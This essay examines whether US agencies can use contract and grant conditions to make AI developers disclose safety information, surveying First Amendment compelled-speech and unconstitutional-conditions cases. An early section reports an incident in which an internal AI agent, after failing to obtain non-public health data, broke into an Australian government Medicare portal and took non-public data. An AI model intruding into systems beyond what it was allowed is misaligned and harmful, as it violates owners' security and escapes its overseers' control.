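# Procurement and funding conditions as routes to AI developer disclosure

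## Why government might buy AI safety information instead of ordering its release

Procurement and funding conditions are promises that a government requires in return for a contract, a grant or some other benefit. Government can use them to learn what AI developers know about the risks of their models. A statute ordering developers to publish this information is more direct, and California and New York have both passed such statutes. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, and one AI developer is already challenging a California disclosure law in court on that ground. Procurement and funding conditions have drawn interest as alternatives because a company that can turn down a contract seems to be in a different position from one under orders.

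"Safety information" here means what a developer knows about a model's dangerous capabilities, failures, safeguards, test results and incidents. Developers publish some of it in system cards, which describe a model's training, test results, risks and safeguards. Most of the underlying records (internal tests, logs of what a model did before release) stay with the developer, which largely decides who else sees them. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief in the California case, Columbia University's Knight Institute complained that large technology companies "gatekeep" information about how their AI systems work. The Institute's support for a disclosure law is notable because it is a free-speech organisation.

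### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia illustrates how much a government can depend on a developer. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself) was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal of the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

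*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out what followed, with dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing a very large number of past agent runs. On September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the email nine days after it arrived.

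The harm was small, but the delay angered ministers. The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", the Associated Press reported in *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing twelve days after its email.

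A duty to report incidents promptly to a named office would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and kept the warning out of a public inbox. But it could not have helped in the first weeks, when OpenAI itself seems not to have known about the incident. A statute or a contract could impose such a duty, though a contract would have needed broad wording because the agent was an internal system, and a clause about incidents involving a purchased product would not have covered it.

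### Regulator, buyer and funder

A government can seek safety information as a regulator, a buyer or a funder. As a regulator, it orders every company in some class to disclose and can punish those that refuse. As a buyer, it asks only the companies that want to sell to it, and those that refuse lose the sale. As a funder, it asks the recipients of grants, public computing time or other support, and companies or laboratories that refuse don't get that support.

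A statute has the widest reach because it binds even developers that have no dealings with the government. Statutes and purchases also usually differ in who receives the information. The AI transparency laws discussed below require publication, while an agency that buys a model can ask for a test report that goes only to its own staff. A private report may suit a developer with trade secrets to protect, but the public learns nothing from it.

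### How courts review compelled speech

Compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make, such as facts that a company must publish about its own product. A court that hears a challenge to such a requirement has to decide how strong the government's justification must be. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes three tests.

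Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say, and few laws survive it. The government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", meaning that its aim is of the highest importance and that it does little beyond serving that aim.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale, such as advertising. Under the test, named *Central Hudson* after a Supreme Court case, the government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and regulate no more than necessary to serve it. A government can win under this test, but it has to bring evidence and defend the law's breadth.

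The lenient test, which also applies to commercial speech, comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. It covers required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Courts uphold them if they reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and are not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on which test the judge picks, and judges have become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since broadened the idea of controversy, though not consistently. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation despite disagreement about the danger. Yet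 courts have also struck down cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The acrylamide and glyphosate rulings should worry anyone drafting an AI safety law, since experts disagree at least as much about AI risk.

Courts have also changed what counts as commercial speech. A district court had relied on *Zauderer* to let California require social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A Ninth Circuit panel reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the reports were not commercial speech and applying strict scrutiny.

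### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first big test for AI developers concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the period in which the data was collected, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Training data is related to safety information as defined above, but separate from it. A law about dangerous capabilities would still face the same legal questions in the same order.

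The newsletter Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that California's training data disclosure law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. The law contains no penalties of its own, and a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. It exempts national security, military and defence systems that a developer makes available only to a federal entity, which matters for procurement because a federal agency that wants the same facts about such a system has to ask for them itself.

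Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued as the law took effect. It asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. Its main claims were that California was compelling it to speak and taking its trade secrets. It also argued that the law was too vague to follow.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the opinion at length in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal first considered whether the summaries were commercial speech. They do not propose a sale, but Ninth Circuit precedent also allows commercial speech to include disclosures that inform the parties to an "actual or potential" transaction. Bernal thought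 the summaries did this for people choosing between AI models. Someone planning to rely on a model for medical questions, for example, might first want to know whether its developer had used certain medical data. xAI argued that the state really wanted to influence the viewpoints of xAI's models by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that; the language about bias came from a labour federation that had backed the bill.

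That ruled out strict scrutiny and left two tests, *Zauderer* and the stricter *Central Hudson*. xAI had itself named *Zauderer* as the right standard for this stage of the argument. Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is all that *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside rules against misleading advertising, and in a 2010 decision it noted that it had applied *Central Hudson* to advertising statements that were not likely to mislead anyone. A law about training data was even further from misleading advertising, so Bernal chose *Central Hudson*.

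The choice made California's victory narrow. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use the summaries. But he accepted that further evidence might show that they had little value for important decisions, or that the state had demanded more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. The company now wants strict scrutiny, and argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. California answers that the summaries are factual product disclosures and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute took the state's side on the standard of review. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the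 state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question about a statute whose list of topics is open-ended. As of November 28 the court had not ruled, according to Popular AI. The law stays in force in the meantime. Even when the ruling comes it will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, although the judges' choice of test will probably guide later cases.

On November 9 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that requiring reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, or on climate-related financial risk, likely violated the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)). If judges treat AI disclosure the same way, a state could face less legal risk in requiring developers to report the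 number of incidents than in requiring them to describe what might go wrong.

### Laws that ask about risk

Two other state laws deal more directly with safety information than AB 2013 does. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish safety frameworks and disclose publicly how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. Both laws are open to the kind of challenge that xAI has brought, and they look more exposed in one respect, because a risk assessment contains judgments about what could happen and how bad it would be, while a list of data sources is a set of facts.

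The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children and on their steps to reduce them. The court objected that the law made businesses "opine" on harmful content, and it applied strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are also more cautious about disclosures that cast a company's product as harmful than about those that only explain how the product works, though they do not present this as a formal rule. If they are right, the information that matters most for safety is the hardest to obtain by statute. However, SB 53 deals with a company's own models and mostly avoids the worry about censorship of other people's speech that the children's law raised. A Ninth Circuit ruling would also not bind the federal courts in New York.

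### The argument for buying, and a first doubt

An agency that wants to know how often a model helps users with dangerous requests could require the vendor to hand over its test results as a term of its next contract. It would not have to wait for a statute to survive judicial review. Federal agencies already write some disclosure terms into their AI contracts. The legal argument is that a developer free to decline a contract is not compelled to speak, so a court has no reason to choose between strict scrutiny, *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*. Such terms are also normal in commerce. A city that buys buses asks about their brakes, and few people would call the manufacturer's answer forced speech.

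A government can control speech with benefits as well as with penalties. For example, an agency could offer a large contract only to developers who announce on their own websites that they share its views on AI risk. No developer would be fined for refusing, but those that needed the money would change what they told the public, and the agency would have bought speech it could not have ordered. Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, US courts do not let the government use a benefit to get someone to give up constitutional rights, even if it had no duty to offer that benefit. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2013, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, to strike down a funding condition that required recipients to profess a government policy. A developer's freedom to decline a contract therefore does not settle whether its conditions are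 constitutional. A court will also consider what the agency asked for and how that relates to what it was paying for.

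## The unconstitutional-conditions rule and the Alliance for Open Society decision

When a government attaches a condition on speech to its funding, two legal principles conflict. One is that anyone who dislikes the condition can decline the money and go on speaking as before. The other is that the government may not deny someone a benefit because of that person's speech. The government still has to be able to set some conditions, or a group that took public money to teach chemistry could spend it on teaching astrology.

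### Benefits and penalties

The usual authority for limiting the government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann taught at Odessa Junior College, a public college in Texas, on a series of one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before state legislative committees and publicly disagreed with the college's governing board. In 1969 the board declined to renew his contract. A trial judge dismissed his lawsuit because he had no tenure and therefore no right to the job.

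The Supreme Court held that Sindermann's lack of tenure was irrelevant to his free-speech claim. A government can refuse a person a benefit for any number of reasons, it said, but not "on a basis that infringes his constitutionally protected interests". Otherwise officials could penalise speech they had no power to forbid. The Court sent the case back so that Sindermann could try to prove why the board had let him go, without deciding whether the college had punished him for his speech.

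Sindermann had already criticized the board, and doing so was not part of his job at the college. Cases are harder when the government writes a speech restriction into the agreement in advance and argues that the restriction only describes what it wants to buy.

The doctrine restricts only conditions that the government could not impose directly by law. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), law schools objected to a statute that withdrew federal funds from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. The Court upheld the statute because Congress could have required equal access directly. A disclosure term that would survive compelled-speech review as a statute would therefore also survive as a contract term.

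### Funding terms before 2013

Taxation With Representation, a non-profit group that wanted to influence tax policy, applied for a tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service rejected the application because the group planned to lobby heavily, which the law does not allow organisations with that status to do. The group argued that this restriction was an unconstitutional condition. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. The justices treated a tax deduction as similar to a cash grant and held that Congress had merely declined to pay for lobbying.

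The group could still lobby if it split itself into two corporations, as its predecessors had done. One would take deductible gifts and not lobby, and the other would lobby with money that donors could not deduct. The tax authorities apparently required only that the two be separately incorporated and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. The Court warned that it would have seen the case differently if Congress had designed its subsidies to suppress "dangerous ideas".

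A year later the government used the same argument to defend a rule for public broadcasters. Congress had barred non-commercial stations from editorialising, meaning broadcasting opinions as the station's own, if they took grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. A station that got only 1% of its income from these grants could not editorialise even with private money, and it had no way to restrict the federal money to its other activities. The majority wrote that Congress could fix the problem by letting stations set up affiliates (separate but related organisations) to editorialise with non-federal funds.

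Justice William Rehnquist objected that the majority had ignored how stations spend money. Grants paid for salaries, training and equipment, which supported everything a station broadcast, including its editorials. He also thought the result arbitrary, since the majority's reasoning seemed to let Congress withdraw a subsidy from a station that editorialised if the subsidy covered all of the station's costs, but not if it covered only some of them. His point about money is serious, and it arose again in the Alliance for Open Society case in 2013.

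Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote the majority opinion in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which concerned Title X, a federal program that pays for family planning services. Regulations issued in 1988 barred Title X projects from counseling patients about abortion as a method of family planning, referring them for abortions or advocating abortion. The regulations also required projects to be physically and financially separate from any abortion-related work. Grantees and doctors sued and lost 5–4.

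Rehnquist distinguished the grantee from the project. A grantee was usually a health-care organisation with several sources of income, and it could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights outside the Title X project. The condition limited only what the government was paying for. He wrote that unconstitutional conditions restrict the recipient rather than a particular program, so that the recipient can't speak freely even outside the program. Doctors on the project accepted its limits when they took the job, and they could say what they liked in their own time.

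Rehnquist's opinion in *Rust* included two qualifications that bear on later disputes. He noted that nothing in the regulations made a doctor "represent as his own any opinion that he does not in fact hold". The doctors had to leave a subject out, but they did not have to endorse the government's view of it. Rehnquist also denied that public money always gives the government control over speech, and cited universities as a place where the First Amendment limits what funders can demand.

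In *United States v. American Library Assn.* (2003), the Court followed *Rust* and upheld a law that required public libraries to install internet filters in return for federal subsidies. Librarians had complained that filters block lawful material along with pornography. Four justices, in the leading opinion, assumed that public libraries could bring an unconstitutional-conditions claim but rejected it. They reasoned that the government was paying for a certain kind of internet access, that staff could easily turn the filters off for a patron who asked, and that a library could offer unfiltered access without federal help.

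The government could try to avoid the unconstitutional-conditions rule by writing a restriction into its definition of the program. For example, it could describe the broadcasting grants as a program for stations that don't editorialise. The Court had already considered this tactic in *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001). Congress funded lawyers for people who could not afford them, including people claiming welfare benefits, but did not let these lawyers argue that a welfare law was invalid. A lawyer had to withdraw if the question came up halfway through a case, and could not answer a judge who asked whether a statute raised a constitutional problem.

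The government argued that Congress had chosen to fund simple benefit claims and leave out complicated ones. Five justices rejected this defence. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress could not always save a funding condition by calling it "a mere definition of its program", because First Amendment protection would then depend on wording. He also reinterpreted *Rust*, saying that the Title X doctors had been passing on the government's own message, which it may control. A legal aid lawyer, by contrast, speaks for a private client, often against the government. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the majority had invented this distinction and that *Rust* applied directly.

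Scalia was right, as Kennedy admitted, that *Rust* had not relied on the idea of government speech. But reading the case that way complicated the rule. Even a condition that restricts only government-funded work can now fail if the government is paying other people to speak for themselves.

### The 2013 decision

The Leadership Act of 2003 paid for work against HIV/AIDS around the world, much of it by non-profit groups. Congress had found that the sex industry helped to spread the disease, and it attached two conditions to the money. The first barred recipients from using the funds to promote or advocate prostitution or sex trafficking. The second, known as the policy requirement, denied funds to any group without "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking", except the World Health Organization, United Nations agencies and two other international bodies. Federal agencies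 enforced the policy requirement by having each recipient state its opposition to prostitution in the award document.

At first the government did not apply the policy requirement to American groups, because the Justice Department had warned that this would be unconstitutional. Blakeman (2015), in *Speech-Conditioned Funding and the First Amendment*, reports that the Bush administration began enforcing it against them in 2005. Alliance for Open Society International and Pathfinder International sued that year. They did not advocate prostitution and did not challenge the spending ban, but they wanted to stay neutral. Some of their work depended on prostitutes' cooperation, and they feared that a public pledge would make that work harder, offend certain host governments and force them to censor privately funded publications and conference talks.

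Federal appeals courts disagreed about the policy requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds*, the D.C. Circuit had upheld it in 2007, in another organisation's case, as a way to choose groups that would reliably convey the government's message. The Second Circuit ruled for Alliance for Open Society, reasoning that making a group say something is worse than making it stay silent. It therefore applied heightened scrutiny, a demanding form of review.

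In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court affirmed the Second Circuit by six votes to two, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Chief Justice John Roberts began by noting that a law ordering everyone to oppose prostitution would plainly violate the First Amendment. The question was whether Congress could require the same statement as a condition of funding. To answer it, Roberts asked where the condition applied, without taking up heightened scrutiny. As the Congressional Research Service points out, he seemed to make no distinction between compelled and prohibited speech.

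A condition is inside the program if it specifies the activities Congress wants to pay for, and outside if Congress uses the money as leverage over what the recipient says elsewhere. Conditions inside the program are normally valid, and a recipient who objects has to decline the funds. Conditions outside it can violate the First Amendment even though the recipient was free to decline. Blakeman considers this a new standard that merged several older doctrines, while the Congressional Research Service describes it as an application of *Regan*, *League of Women Voters* and *Rust*. The Court had already distinguished between a grantee and its project in *Rust*.

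Roberts then applied the test to the policy requirement. The government conceded that the spending ban was enough by itself to keep federal money from being used to promote prostitution, so the policy requirement had to have some other effect. Roberts reasoned that it also restricted a group's private work, because a group that has professed a belief to get a grant can't drop the belief, or claim to be neutral, when it acts "on its own time and dime". He wrote that Congress had therefore gone beyond defining the program to "defining the recipient".

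The government answered that groups could use affiliates, an argument that had worked in earlier cases. During the lawsuit, its agencies had issued guidelines that let a recipient work with affiliates that had not made the pledge, provided they were independent enough, judged by factors such as separate staff, accounts, premises and signs. A group could take the money, make the pledge and leave other views to an affiliate, or it could keep its own views by refusing the money and setting up an affiliate to run the federally funded work.

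Roberts rejected both arrangements. Affiliates had helped in *Regan* because they could carry out activities that the subsidy did not cover. They cannot help when the recipient must profess a belief as its own. If the affiliate is separate, its speech does not express the recipient's beliefs, but if the public identifies the two, the recipient can contradict its pledge "only at the price of evident hypocrisy".

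Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line between conditions inside a funding program and those outside it is "hardly clear", partly because the government can always define a program broadly enough to include the condition. Under *Velazquez*, the government cannot do this "in every case", which implies that it sometimes can, but neither opinion gives a method for telling when. *Alliance for Open Society* was easier than most cases because a separate spending ban already defined the program's limits. A judge would have much less to go on if a contract for an AI model contained only a single broadly worded clause.

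### Scalia's dissent and the majority's answers

Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the policy requirement was an ordinary way to pick suitable agents. He reasoned that governments routinely take sides, preferring solar energy to coal or healthy eating to unhealthy eating, and may hire people who share their preferences. A healthy-eating program, he wrote, need not be run by the "American Gourmet Society", which has nothing against healthy food but doesn't insist on it.

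Roberts replied that the policy requirement was more than a way to select recipients, because it continued to bind them after they had won a grant, and the government could end the grant if they departed from it. The government had also told the Court that it wanted recipients to adopt its stance, which went beyond looking for groups that already agreed. The reply is incomplete, because Roberts implied that an agency may still enlist its allies, and an applicant who hopes to be chosen will see little difference between preferring groups that share the government's view and requiring them to share it. Scalia made the same complaint. He thought courts could not tell the two apart and predicted frequent lawsuits by groups that had lost funding for ideological reasons.

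Scalia's argument covered only conditions relevant to the government's program. He accepted that the government could not turn away bidders for defence contracts because they refused to condemn prostitution. But he saw the fight against prostitution as part of the government's strategy against HIV, and thought a group that tolerated prostitution could harm that strategy wherever it spoke. He was "at a loss to explain" what the distinction between speech inside and outside a funded program had to do with the First Amendment. He argued that the distinction had mattered in *Rust* only because the government was neutral about abortion outside the family planning program.

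The majority answered that earlier cases had not confined the doctrine to irrelevant conditions. *League of Women Voters* is the obvious precedent, although Scalia read it as a case about a ban that undercut the broadcasting law's aim of encouraging lively debate. Roberts added that the policy requirement not only stopped groups from undermining the program but also made them "pledge allegiance" to the government's policy, so even a group that only wanted to stay silent would lose its funding.

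Scalia argued that the pledge was not coercive because nobody had to apply for the money. He called it "the reasonable price of admission" to a limited spending program, and said that groups that disliked it were as free as they had been before Congress created the program. Roberts answered briefly that, under the Court's cases, a condition can be unconstitutional even if the offer is not too good to refuse. He repeated the principle from *Perry* that government may not deny a benefit on a basis that infringes free speech. That is an adequate answer from precedent, but it doesn't explain why a condition that people are free to refuse should violate the Constitution. Legal scholars have had to supply that explanation.

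Finally, Scalia argued that money is fungible. A group that runs its AIDS work on federal funds has more of its own money left to spend on causes the government opposes. Roberts answered that this argument assumes federal money replaces private money rather than paying for new work, and that the government had offered no evidence for the assumption. He added that *League of Women Voters* would have been decided the other way if the argument were right. Scalia called the demand for evidence "quite naive".

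Scalia's economic point is hard to dismiss, and Rehnquist had made much the same one about broadcasters. But almost every grant frees some of the recipient's own money, so a court that fully accepted the argument would let the government attach terms to everything a recipient says. Scalia's relevance requirement would be the only limit, and agencies can usually find some connection between a topic and a program.

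Scalia also disputed the majority's reading of *Regan*. He said that the option of lobbying through a separate corporation appeared there in a footnote and was not essential to the result. The main text of *Regan* does describe this arrangement, and the footnote only adds detail. But three justices in *Regan* wrote separately to stress the arrangement, which suggests that the *Regan* majority relied on it less than those three wanted.

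### The 2020 decision and foreign organisations

The government read the 2013 decision as protecting only American groups and kept applying the policy requirement to their foreign affiliates, which were separately incorporated abroad but often used the same name and logo. The American groups went back to court and won in the lower courts. In 2020 the Supreme Court reversed 5–3, with Kagan again not taking part.

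Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion in the 2020 decision reasoned that foreign citizens outside US territory and foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that American corporate law treats separately incorporated organisations as separate legal persons with their own rights. The foreign affiliates therefore had no First Amendment rights of their own and could not claim those of their American partners. Kavanaugh wrote that any confusion between the two among audiences resulted from the American groups' choice to affiliate with foreign ones, and that the American groups could issue a disclaimer.

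Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the dissenters, thought this missed the point because the lawsuit was about the American groups' speech. The 2013 decision had recognised that a group looks hypocritical when an affiliate closely identified with it says the opposite. Breyer saw the same harm when the government required the foreign affiliate to make the pledge. His reading of the 2013 opinion seems better, but the majority's rule is now the law. Five years earlier, Blakeman, then a law student, had argued that the 2013 decision would do little for free speech in foreign aid because Congress could send the money to foreign organisations instead.

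The 2020 decision probably means that a developer incorporated and operating in France or China cannot challenge a US agency's terms under the First Amendment. It can only refuse them or negotiate. Its American subsidiary, however, has free-speech rights of its own because it is incorporated in the United States. An agency's demand concerning the subsidiary's own speech would have to satisfy the 2013 test. The majority also left open the possibility that foreign citizens in the United States have some constitutional rights, so a foreign developer with substantial operations in the country might have an argument that the foreign affiliates in that case did not.

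### Why a freely accepted condition can be unconstitutional

The Court has never settled on a theory of the doctrine. Kathleen Sullivan's article *Unconstitutional Conditions* (1989) is the usual starting point. Sullivan, who had worked on the challengers' side in *Rust*, found the existing explanations inadequate. For example, to call a condition coercive, a judge needs a baseline for what the recipient was entitled to before the offer, and the cases do not supply one. She was also dissatisfied with the idea that a condition is acceptable if it is closely enough related to the benefit, roughly the approach Scalia took in 2013.

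Sullivan's own account concerns the combined effect of many such bargains on society, rather than the individual bargain. A government that hands out jobs, grants, licences and contracts can gradually shift the balance of power between itself and everyone who holds rights. It can favour people who say what it likes over people who don't. Those who depend most on public money will end up with the least freedom. She concluded that courts should review a condition that puts pressure on an important liberty as strictly as they would review a direct order. Her standard is stricter than Roberts's inside/outside test, which lets the government attach many speech conditions without special justification.

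Mitchell Berman tried to defend the idea of coercion in *Coercion Without Baselines* (2001). He starts with what the government will do if the person refuses. Suppose a college will not renew a teacher's contract unless he stops criticising its board. If the college would be letting him go to punish or discourage protected speech, both doing so and threatening to do so are wrong, however easily he could find another job. If the government has a legitimate reason to withhold the benefit, such as not wanting to pay for lobbying, the offer is not coercive.

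Berman's approach explains the difference between *Perry* and *Regan* well. But it requires judges to identify the government's purpose, and in close cases they disagree about it. Rehnquist thought Congress had barred public stations from editorializing to keep taxpayers from funding the opinions of station managers. The majority doubted that this explained so broad a ban.

In *Purchasing Submission* (2021), Philip Hamburger argues that the recipient's consent is mostly irrelevant, because the Constitution limits the government's powers by law and a private party can't enlarge those powers by agreeing to a condition. He also objects to conditions because they let an agency control behaviour without a statute or court enforcement. The agency can write the rule into an award document and cut off the money when someone disobeys. His theory would invalidate many conditions that the Court accepts.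 The Court still treats declining the money as the normal remedy, which makes consent central to most cases.

In *Bargaining with the State* (1993), Richard Epstein is concerned with the government's monopoly power. When the government is the only source of something people need, such as access to public roads, each person may sensibly accept a term that leaves everyone worse off once all have accepted it. Courts can't easily stop the government from holding monopolies, so they limit the terms it can demand. On this view, a condition deserves less suspicion when the recipient has plenty of other customers or funders. The Court's test doesn't include that factor. The stations in *League of Women Voters* won partly because they had other money and the ban restricted how they used it.

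## Reporting facts, giving opinions and professing beliefs

The non-profit groups that won in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2013 had objected to professing a belief that Congress had chosen for them. An agency buying an AI model usually wants facts from the seller, such as test results or a list of failures. The Court did not decide whether a funder may require a recipient to report facts, and its opinion contains language that supports either answer.

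A developer could point to the principle Roberts began with, that free speech stops the government from "telling people what they must say". In the 2006 case about military recruiters, law schools that sent emails or posted notices for other employers had to do the same for the military. The Court said that compelled statements of fact get First Amendment scrutiny, just as compelled opinions do, but it upheld the requirement because the notices were incidental to equal access and were nothing like a pledge.

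An agency could point to the narrower terms of the 2013 holding. Roberts objected to the required "affirmation of a belief that by its nature cannot be confined" to the funded program. A test result can be confined to the program because the agency's staff read it to decide whether to buy, and the developer need not say anything to anyone else.

A reported fact also limits what the developer can honestly say elsewhere. A company that tells the Army its model failed a tenth of its safety tests can't honestly tell other customers that the model passed them all. But that claim would be false whether or not the company had reported the results, and laws against deceiving customers already forbid it. The company can still stay silent in public or argue that the tests were poor. By contrast, a group that had pledged its opposition to prostitution could not go back to being neutral. *Alliance for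 Open Society* therefore seems to allow most terms that require reporting facts, at least when the facts concern what the agency is buying.

### Facts, judgments and beliefs

This argument requires telling facts from beliefs, and much safety information lies between the two. A fact here is something an outsider could check against records or by repeating a test. A judgment is a conclusion on which competent people with the same evidence could disagree, such as a forecast or a rating of how serious a failure was. A belief is a commitment to a view about what is right or what policy should be.

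It also matters who chooses the answer. In the HIV program, the agencies supplied the answer and even the reasons for it, the "psychological and physical risks" of prostitution. A contract term that requires a developer's own estimate of a risk makes the developer give an answer, but not one it thinks is false. The difference shrinks if the agency will buy only from developers that give one answer.

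Facts can be politically charged as well. Illinois requires many non-profit groups to disclose aggregate data on the race, gender and other demographics of their board members and officers. An organisation opposed to affirmative action sued, arguing that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and a federal appeals court revived the challenge on November 18, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Appeals court revives Trump challenge to Illinois’ nonprofit diversity disclosure law*). The Illinois law is a direct order rather than a contract term, but the lawsuit shows that a developer could bring a free-speech claim even if it were required to disclose only facts.

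### Workplace notices and labour violations

The closest precedents on contractors come from labour law. In 2001 President George W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003). The dispute was over whether the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions. As a later judge summarised it, a notice of "undisputed employee rights" did not conflict with that Act. Although *Chao* comes from an influential appeals court, it therefore carries little weight on whether disclosure terms comply with the First Amendment.

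President Barack Obama replaced Bush's notice with one about the right to form or join a union. Manufacturers challenged it, partly on free-speech grounds, and lost in the federal district court in Washington in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Perez* (2015). Two years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had struck down a very similar notice that the National Labor Relations Board wanted most private employers to post. It relied on a labour statute that protects employers' speech, which it interpreted using First Amendment cases. The main difference was that Obama's rule bound only companies that chose to do business with the federal government.

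*Perez* is therefore the most encouraging precedent for an agency that hopes to require by contract what it could not require by regulation. But a district court's decision does not bind other judges. The notice was also an easy case because the government wrote the words, which described the law, and contractors revealed nothing about themselves.

A contractor that has to report its own failings is in a different position. In 2014 Obama ordered companies bidding for contracts worth more than $500,000 to disclose any violations in the previous three years of 14 federal labour laws and equivalent state laws. The implementing rules required winners to update their disclosures every six months, and the reports went into a public database. "Violations" counted whether or not they occurred on government work, and included accusations by agency staff that no judge had yet heard. Contractors' associations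 sued in Texas, in *Associated Builders and Contractors v. Rung*.

In *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016), Judge Marcia Crone blocked the reporting requirement the day before it was due to take effect. She wrote that it forced contractors to "publicly condemn" themselves over charges they might be contesting or had settled without admitting guilt. The government argued that the reports were factual and uncontroversial, but Crone disagreed because the rule treated "the opinions of agency employees" as if they were established violations. Many such accusations fail, but others are usually upheld. In 2015, the National Labor Relations Board's complaints succeeded 88% of the time before its own judges and the board itself, and appeals courts at least partly enforced 80% of the board's decisions.

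Crone relied on a D.C. Circuit decision about "conflict minerals", which come from war zones. The Securities and Exchange Commission had required companies to report publicly whether they used them, and the D.C. Circuit found this a controversial disclosure that the government had not justified. The government's lawyers in Texas said that contractors could post their own explanations beside the reports. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected that defence, reasoning that a chance to explain reduces the harm of compelled speech but does not remove it. Crone also found no good evidence that unproven accusations on private projects predicted poor work on public ones. The studies the government cited mostly covered the most serious violations, in closed cases.

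Her ruling is the most worrying precedent for disclosure terms, but it has weaknesses. She treated the contract condition almost as if it were a direct order, requiring it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In her First Amendment analysis, she did not mention *Alliance for Open Society* or consider whether the reports concerned the work the government was buying. The ruling was preliminary and came three days after the hearing. She also gave other grounds for the injunction, including that the president had probably exceeded his authority. Congress cancelled the rule in 2017, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

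The result in *Rung* might have been the same under the 2013 test, since the rule covered a company's private work. A narrower rule could fare better. Before Obama's order, contractors had to report proceedings only if they arose from a federal award and had reached a final outcome. Crone contrasted the new duty with this older one, which she did not criticise. The law firm Paul Hastings noted that she also left in force a requirement that contractors give workers details of their pay. Payslips are also required statements of fact, but they go to the people who need them and contain no accusations.

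### Private reports and published ones

Publicity was central to Crone's reasoning. She described damage to contractors' public reputations, and the conflict minerals decision she followed contrasted a company that has to condemn itself with a government that conveys its own views. An agency could use that distinction by receiving a developer's report in confidence and publishing its own conclusions under its own name. The developer would then be free to dispute the agency's account, although trade-secret law or the contract might limit what the agency could release.

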